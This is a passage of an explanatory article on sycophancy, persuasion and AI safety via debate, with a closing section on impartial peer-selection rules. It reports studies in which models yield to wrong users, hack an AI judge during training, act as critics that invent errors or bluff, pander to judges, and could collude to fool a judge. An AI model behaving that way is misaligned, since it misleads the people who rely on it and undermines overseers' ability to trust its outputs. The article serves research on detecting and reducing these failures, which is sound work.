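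OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory feature made the problem worse, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update because its other tests were positive. Those tests included small trials with users, who were unlikely to object to a model designed to please them.

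### Newer models

More recent models are still sycophantic in some ways, but the best of them are much harder to talk out of a correct answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more considerations supporting the user's view than opposing it, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Some of these answers may still have been right, since the user's view sometimes deserves more support.

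In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell good corrections from bad ones. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly, and had a simulated user argue for a different answer. Two GPT-6 models gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations, while Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of pressure.

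A low rate could just mean that a model is stubborn, so the researchers also measured how well it discriminated between right and wrong users. If H is the share of right users a model gives in to, and F is the share of wrong ones,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives in to 80% of right users and 25% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.67, or about 1.5. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. The DeepSeek and Ministral models all scored below 0.9, and Llama gave in too often for a reliable estimate.

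Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Telling models to change their answers only for good reasons mostly made them more stubborn. When users claimed authority, for example, this instruction cut Llama's rate of giving in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for right users from 99% to 38%.

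In professional work, models may resist pressure that changes people's judgments. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) asked nine models to estimate accounting balances from documents, then had the client's finance chief say without evidence that the estimate was too high. None of the models lowered its estimates significantly. Wang also cites a benchmark in which advanced models accepted an authoritative false claim on at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model.

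These findings suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy when a question has a known answer. The right amount of support is harder to determine when someone asks for advice about a personal decision. The studies can't show how much of the difference between models comes from preference training, because they compare finished products that differ in many other ways.

### Tuning for a leaderboard

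Developers have a similar incentive when they compete for votes on public leaderboards. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had released a different version to the public. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

The Leaderboard Illusion, the study that counted Meta's 27 private variants, argued that companies could gain an unfair advantage by testing many models and publishing only the best result. The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models, and that it wasn't unfair if one chose to submit more than others.

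Choosing the highest-rated of many variants can raise a rating through luck or through voters' real preferences. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The operators can remove this error by discarding the test votes and rating the chosen model again. But if voters really do prefer one variant, its advantage will remain after new votes. It may still be a worse model if voters prefer it for the length or tone of its answers. Giving every developer the same number of tests would make the contest fairer but wouldn't solve this problem.

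### Selection without strategy

An agent can become less accurate under competition without trying to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created groups of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

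In one market, agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. After 25 rounds, average use had fallen from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. In another market, tokens were free but each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Accuracy in that market rose from 37% to 94%.

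Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, and the agents received no feedback. Agents that showed their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so a market that removed expensive agents also removed accurate ones. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with token pricing, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

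To check whether rewriting the prompts changed the agents even without selection, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although the change wasn't statistically significant. The fall in accuracy under token pricing therefore can't be because rewriting generally makes agents less accurate.

This market had no audience to persuade, and the researchers deliberately limited it to one model and one kind of problem. It still matters for audience choice because it shows that a fall in accuracy isn't evidence of an intention to deceive. Customers who cared only about price and speed and never checked the arithmetic could cause the same fall.

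### When audience choice tracks quality

Checking can change which texts win. In the example of the sales pitches, suppose the audience notices an unsupported claim with probability c and always rejects a pitch when it does. If the audience doesn't notice, the pitch wins with probability w as before, so its overall chance of winning is

(1 − c)w.

With w = 0.6, unsupported claims spread only if the audience notices fewer than one in six of them. If such claims are more appealing, with w = 0.75, the threshold rises to one in three. Honesty is therefore the better strategy when the audience catches enough of these claims before it chooses, even if it misses some.

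In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The difference in size between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. About 91% of the theories were false. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies higher, so training on those ratings could have made the model more likely to promote falsehoods.

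Costello and colleagues then told a standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them stayed about the same, at 11.0. The instruction made persuasion and accuracy more compatible because the true side had more good arguments.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the role of feedback more directly. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, repeated conversations were not enough to reveal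 that the inaccurate adviser was always wrong, and it persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

The evidence doesn't support a general trade-off between winning approval and being accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same basic training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Llama won more votes on social media while inventing fewer numbers. Even in the Old Bailey trials, honest arguments could influence the juror.

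The problem extends beyond claims that nobody can check. Comparing a pitch with the product description in Moloch's Bargain could have exposed a false claim about a phone case or a watch, but the shoppers' task was to choose between pitches. Some other side effects, such as populist slogans and flattery, aren't factual claims, so fact-checking wouldn't remove them. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

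A user can rate an answer as soon as it appears, but may need weeks to find out whether the advice was any good. If developers train on the immediate rating, the user's later experience can't correct the reward unless someone collects it and adds it.

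## Does an opponent make persuasion serve the truth?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, two sales pitches competed for the same shoppers, but neither seller could point out the other's false claims. Opposing lawyers can do this in court, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems against opponents that can do it too.

In their game, two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to win, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Developers need the debate only during training. Afterward they can use an agent's first answer on its own.

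Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation, and a judge picks the winner. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places, but each agent has a reason to raise the most damaging objection to the other's answer, so an answer that survives is probably a good one.

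This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Some arithmetic shows what the claim has to mean. Suppose that without an opponent, a judge accepts a true answer with probability t and a persuasive false one with probability f. An opponent talks the judge out of a true answer with probability s and out of a false one with probability e. Honesty wins more often if

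t(1 − s) > f(1 − e).

Suppose a lone advocate wins 70% of the time with a true answer (t = 0.7) and 80% of the time with a false one (f = 0.8), and so does better by lying. If an opponent defeats half of the false answers that would have won and a fifth of the true ones, a true answer wins 56% of the time and a false one 40%. If the opponent defeats half of each, a true answer wins 35% of the time and a false one still wins 40%, so lying is again the better strategy. An eloquent opponent therefore helps only if false answers are easier to attack than true ones. The limit on what two rival proposals can reveal, described in the section on exaggeration, doesn't apply if the judge can check claims in this way.

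### Checking one branch of an argument

A short debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through alone. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the numbers up to 50, which include 15 primes, and the rest, which include 10. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half, and so on. After about seven splits they reach a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only needs to see that 91 is 7 × 13. Starting from a trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

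Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a measure of how much this adds. Take a judge that works in polynomial time, which means that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single advocate offers solutions for it to check, it can settle those in NP. If two opponents alternate for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In a debate with one statement each, x from Alice and y from Bob, Alice should win if

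there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (x, y).

Each further pair of turns adds another "there is" and "for every". The game of Go has the same structure. A novice can't tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can count the score after another champion has played against it.

The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. In their one experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the agents could reveal only genuine pixels, whereas agents that debate in language can make false statements.

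### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-number debate, Bob can always tell which half is wrong. In other arguments, he may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither of them can tell which. If Bob has to attack one step, he will pick a sound one 99% of the time.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose unplanned in debates that Barnes ran in 2020, and proposes a remedy that gives the two sides different jobs.

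1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Bob no longer has to find the bad step. He can give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely if the steps are independent. Alice can't show that any of these figures is wrong, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

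Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the probability of its conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is unstable, since lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's to 37% if the steps fail independently. An argument that needs any 90 of the 100 is much more stable, because on average only one step fails, and the chance that more than ten fail is at most 1 in 11, even if failures tend to occur together.

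The researchers compare this to software review. A reviewer who can't find a bug can still ask for so many tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. But the method also rejects some correct arguments because they are delicate. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### One advocate or two

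Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer and the judge can often ask questions. Ordinary preference training resembles consultancy because the model presents its answer and no opponent argues against it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single consultant arguing for a randomly chosen answer. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

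The consultants were more persuasive when they were right. When a consultant disagreed with a judge who was wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time, compared with 51% when the judge was right. But judges were more often right than wrong to begin with, so consultants who disagreed with the judge corrected 62 wrong judgments and changed 71 correct ones to wrong. Among people with mainstream views, a correct judge ended up wrong in 22.9% of sessions with consultancy and 8.6% with debate. For skeptics, debate's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

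Earlier results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and debate did better than consultancy. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying, but this rule was dropped in the 2023 experiment because even a strong human debater may misread the story.

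In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a story the judge could not read, and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves. Training also raised the share of the judge's votes won by consultants, which argue without an opponent, from 36% to 50%. But the consultants became repetitive, and most of the quotations in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

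These experiments may measure how well debaters find quotations more than how well they refute lies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

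### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments tested finished models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effect of an opponent during training. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model does the judging, to train a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and stayed the same throughout training.

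In the baseline, the model proposed a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. In these two versions, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key only to measure the results. In a third version, they used it to reward correct answers directly.

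| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The researchers are highly confident that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that their calculation overstates this confidence because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

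What happened after the peak matters more in practice. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 5 of the wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.70. Later in training, the model still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 25 of the wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.93, although the model is no better at mathematics. This is judge hacking, which means winning an evaluator's approval through its systematic errors instead of better work.

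Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge classifies correctly, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts and FN the number of right ones it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

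The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a random one. In the example, it falls from 0.76 to 0.25. In the experiment, it fell steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer when the judge heard a critic.

Developers use a model as judge mainly for tasks that have no answer key. Without one, they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. If they go by the reward, they will keep training while the model gets worse. A method that reaches a slightly lower accuracy and stays there could therefore be more useful than one that peaks higher and then declines.

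Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate in this comparison, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so some of the delay in judge hacking could come from slower training. A second experiment gives better evidence that the arguments themselves mattered. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed more reliable, and accuracy was higher, when the proposer could reply to the critic than when the critic had the last word. With the normal judge, allowing a reply had made no difference.

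Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, as in preference training. The model learned to hack this judge even faster than in the baseline, so having a rival isn't enough if the rival can't point out mistakes.

### Why the critics needed word limits

In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer responses and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. If the critic nearly always wins, the proposer gets almost no reward whether its solution is right or wrong, so training does little to favor correct solutions.

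Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in these trials. Limiting the critic's response to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limits, the critics didn't become honest. Under the standard instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward came from persuading the judge that the proposer was wrong. Some of its criticisms identified real gaps, while others were trivial or relied on emphatic language. With the weakened judge, critics often invented errors.

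Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who should make the best case whatever the facts. Only the proposer's first answer matters after training, and it should become more accurate as long as false answers are easier to attack than true ones. The reward that made critics less honest also made proposers more honest. When the researchers told a proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it.

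Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up, with mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the model in training. Proposers became more accurate even while the judge got worse. Critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, as Kenton and colleagues describe.

The inequality from the start of this section shows how both can happen. Suppose critics become so persuasive that they defeat 80% of true answers and 95% of false ones. With t and f as before, the judge now accepts only 14% of correct answers, but it accepts only 4% of false ones, so the proposer still gains by being right.

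Developers would have less reason to worry about such a judge if they were sure the ratio would last. But they can't monitor it without an answer key, and the incentive would disappear if critics learned to defeat every answer. The two studies also differ in too many ways to show why judge hacking was worse in one of them. For example, Wells and colleagues restricted how much their model could reason because it had nearly mastered its problems at the start.

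### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again.

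Accuracy among these people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the real effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so even choosing at random afterward would have raised its average accuracy to 50%. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

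People who were more confident were more often right. After a debate, 75% of judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. When the researchers combined individual judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

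Results for model judges varied. The table shows their accuracy without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the judge models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them little but could still mislead them with false arguments. This doesn't explain why Gemma, which had more to learn, did worst. A small model may be unable to evaluate the arguments of a much stronger one.

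The title's contrast between people and models is also too simple. Rahman and colleagues found that model judges given a human profile, including views on COVID-19, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

A panel of judges might correct individual errors, but only if the judges make different ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in being right gave in to the others 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in being wrong. In panels of different models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively, so discussion was more likely to help. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant with seven judges but not with three.

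### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a more specific explanation of why debate helps some model judges and not others. Their critic decided whether the proposer's solution was right and then argued for its own view, so it could agree with the proposer. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

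Judges were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, judges scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher with debate than with consultancy, though one of these gains shrank to 0.07 with simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, the difference was close to zero. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers.

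In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good at it. The debater was better at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

In the successful pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always checked the solution themselves. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts with only a proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic was added. It tended to summarize the critique instead of checking it.

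Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and found an improvement in five of eight pairings. Even successful judges depended heavily on the critic. One such judge was right in 88% of cases when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of this difference may arise because the critic tends to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think judges often just approve the critic's view.

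A judge who always copies the critic becomes as accurate as the critic, which is an improvement if the critic is better informed and says what it believes. But a critic whose reward is 1 − r gains by opposing every solution, and a judge who copied that critic would reject them all. A reader of the post objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the experiment therefore doesn't test debate. The experiment does show how much useful information a critic can provide before training gives it a reason to mislead the judge.

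In these experiments, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies added nothing. The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment did benefit from a reply, possibly because the critics there had learned to bluff, which gave the proposer false claims to correct.

### Which side a debater chooses

Debate can't reward honesty if researchers assign the answers. When two debaters must defend opposite answers, one of them has to argue for a false answer, and training makes that debater better at it. Kenton and colleagues therefore let a proposer in their experiment choose its own answer.

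Debaters that can choose their side may still pander to the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then told each model that the judge was someone likely to hold the opposite view, and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

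The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not told to hold any particular view. It found models more persuasive when they defended their originally stated beliefs, so the models gave up an advantage by trying to match the judge. This gives some support to the central claim, but another model, which compared arguments in pairs, rated those that went against a debater's beliefs as higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance. The second speaker also had a significant advantage, whichever side it argued, when it could reply to the first within each round.

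### When winning and truth coincide

An honest answer is the best way to win a debate only if debaters are free to give it and false answers are easier to defeat than true ones. The second condition requires a critic who can find the flaw in a false answer, or at least show that the argument for it is too fragile to trust. It also requires a judge who can check the criticism and is not so easily influenced that the critic can win without finding anything.

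A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still be unable to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train two critics. One was trained to classify solutions as right or wrong and learned to do it well. The other was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict and improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to sway. A critic has an easier task in ordinary debate training, where it only has to make the judge doubt the solution.

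These conditions can also stop holding as debaters improve. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) evolved instructions for debaters over 20 generations, keeping the best and having a model write variations on them. Some instructions called for reasoned argument and others for emotional appeals, deception or other tactics. One version of the experiment selected instructions that won debates, while the other selected those that helped the judge find the right answer.

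Selecting for persuasion produced equal or better test accuracy and narrowed the gap between performance on the original questions and on new ones by up to 13.94%. In one of the smaller experiments, with ten questions, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts. But in an example with 100 questions, reasoned argument led for most of the run until deception overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues stopped there, so the experiment can't show whether more selection would have made judges less accurate.

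The debaters also have to try to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that two AI systems could cooperate to fool the judge if they already share a goal that conflicts with the judge's. They propose starting with models that don't collude and rewarding competition from then on. This would work only if developers can tell that a model isn't colluding at the start.

The best evidence for debate training comes from mathematics, where each problem has one right answer and a critic can point to a particular line. A critic of a research plan or a piece of advice may have nothing that specific to point to, so a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only persuasive. Kenton and colleagues name such tasks as the most important to try next.

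## What changes when the evaluators are also candidates?

When a group chooses one of its own members, every evaluator is also a candidate, so a vote can affect the voter's own chances. A debate judge, by contrast, has nothing to gain from either side's victory. In Athens in the 5th century BC, citizens could vote to expel a fellow citizen from the city. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) point out in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* that anyone who feared expulsion had a reason to vote for another unpopular citizen, whether or not that citizen deserved it.

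### Winning by voting for someone else

Suppose four colleagues, A, B, C and D, give a prize to whoever gets the most votes. Nobody may vote for themselves, and ties go to A. C votes for A, while A and D vote for B. If B thinks A is the best of the other three and votes that way, A and B tie and A wins. If B votes for C instead, B wins with two votes to one each for A and C. B gains no votes by switching, but takes one from the only serious rival and gives it to someone too far behind to win.

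A different tie-breaking rule wouldn't help. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) considers a group in which everyone receives exactly one vote. Whoever wins the tie would have lost by voting for someone else, who would then have had two votes. A winner who preferred that other person therefore had to vote dishonestly to win.

A rule is impartial if no one's vote can affect that person's own chance of winning. A vote can still affect which of the others wins. Holzman and Moulin assume that people care only about whether they themselves win, but have an honest opinion about who else deserves to win. Under an impartial rule, such people gain nothing by hiding that opinion.

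### Why a rule without chance falls short

An impartial rule is easy to design if odd results are acceptable. A group could name one member as the default winner, ignore that member's vote, and give the prize to anyone else who gets a majority of the remaining votes. The default winner may then win without receiving a single vote. Alternatively, one member could choose the default winner, who would always have at least that member's vote. But the member who chooses can never win, even if everyone else votes for them.

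Holzman and Moulin prove that every impartial rule that doesn't use chance must sometimes choose someone with no votes or pass over someone whom everyone else named. Their proof is difficult because they require everyone to vote. If people may abstain, it is easy to show that someone without votes must sometimes beat someone with votes. Suppose everyone abstains and the rule picks A. If A votes for B instead, A still wins with no votes although B has one, because the rule is impartial and A's vote can't change whether A wins.

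*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that giving out more prizes doesn't solve the problem if the number is fixed and at least one person must miss out. It illustrates this with a version of *Survivor* in which players vote for people they trust, may abstain, and must eliminate one player. If only one player receives votes, no impartial rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee that this player stays.

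The argument can be made with three players, Ann, Ben and Cara. Exactly one must leave, and a player's own vote can't affect whether that player leaves. Suppose Cara leaves when nobody votes. If only Ann votes, and she votes for Cara, Cara must stay because she has the only vote. Ann also stays, as she did when she abstained, so Ben leaves. By the same reasoning, Ann leaves if only Ben votes for Cara. If both vote for Cara, Ann must still leave, because adding her own vote to Ben's can't save her. Ben must leave for the same reason, which contradicts the rule that only one player leaves.

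The problem is easier if the number of winners can vary. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) describes a rule by Tamura and Ohseto for groups in which each person has one vote. The rule selects everyone tied for the most votes. If there is a single leader, it also selects anyone who is one vote behind and voted for the leader. In the example with four colleagues, A and B both win, whether B votes for A or for C. The rule can select many people, but a variant that breaks ties in a fixed order never selects more than two.

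Olckers and Walsh, who survey research on peer selection, call this flexibility in the number of winners crucial. Some awards already allow it. The Fields Medal, for example, goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

If there must be exactly one winner, a rule can do better by using chance. Alon and colleagues propose a random partition, in which a coin flip makes each member either a voter or a candidate. The candidate with the most votes from the voters wins. The rule is impartial because voters can't win and candidates' votes don't count.

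Researchers judge such a rule by comparing the winner's average number of votes with the number held by the most popular member. Suppose there is only one vote in a large group, from A to B. That vote counts only if B becomes a candidate and A becomes a voter, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise B has no advantage and will almost certainly lose. The winner therefore averages about a quarter of a vote, compared with one for the most popular member.

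The rule never does worse than this. If the most popular member has m votes, they become a candidate half the time, and on average half of their supporters become voters. The winner must have at least as many counted votes as they do, so the winner's average is at least

1/2 × m/2 = m/4.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) shows that the guarantee rises to 37.5% if the most popular member has two votes and to about 44% if they have ten, and approaches 50% as the number of votes grows.

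Fischer and Klimm also propose the permutation rule, which uses more of the votes. It considers members one at a time in random order and keeps a provisional leader. Each new member takes the lead if they have at least as many votes as the leader. This comparison counts only votes from members already considered, excluding any cast by the leader. A member's vote therefore counts only after that member can no longer win.

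This rule guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least half as many votes as the most popular member. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof. Suppose the most popular member has four votes. The number of those four voters who come before this member in the order is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it is three, then either this member takes the lead with three votes, or the current leader already has at least three. The leader's count never falls, so the final winner also has at least three. The same reasoning applies to the other cases, so the winner has at least two votes on average, which is half of four.

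No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of votes is more than half the highest vote count. Suppose only A and B vote, and they vote for each other. At least one of them, say A, wins no more than half the time. If A then abstains, the only remaining vote is B's vote for A, but A's chance of winning stays the same because an impartial rule doesn't let A's vote affect it.

Elections in which almost everyone abstains are unusual, and the permutation rule does better in more ordinary ones. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm show that it guarantees two thirds when everyone casts exactly one vote. Bousquet and colleagues show that even when people may abstain, the rule's guarantee approaches three quarters as the most popular member's votes increase, but goes no higher.

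They also propose a three-step slicing rule that can come as close to 100% as its designer wants if the most popular member has enough votes. The number of votes needed depends on how close the designer wants to get, not on the size of the group.

1. Choose a small random sample of members, say 10%, who can vote but can't win.
2. Use their votes to estimate how popular everyone else is. Someone with 20 votes from the sample probably has about 200 in total.
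3. Sort the remaining members into groups by estimated popularity and consider the least popular group first, counting only votes from people who can no longer win.

By the time the rule reaches the strongest candidates, it can count nearly everyone else's vote, whereas the permutation rule may reach a strong candidate before most of their supporters.

### What impartiality doesn't prevent

An impartial rule stops A's vote from helping A, but A and B can still agree to vote for each other. Each gives up nothing by doing so and may gain from the other's vote. Preventing this would make the votes almost useless. Alon and colleagues prove that if a rule leaves no pair of members able to gain by colluding, it can guarantee at most 1/(n − 1) of the leader's votes in a group of n. In a group of 100 that is 1/99, barely more than the 1/100 guaranteed by choosing a member at random.

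People may also trade favors without an agreement. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* (2011) describes a game in which members of six research laboratories submitted solutions and reviewed one another's. Under open review, each solution a player accepted raised by 2% the chance that others would accept that player's next one. Closed review showed no significant effect. The evidence is thin, since only three laboratories played the open version and the effect there was barely significant.

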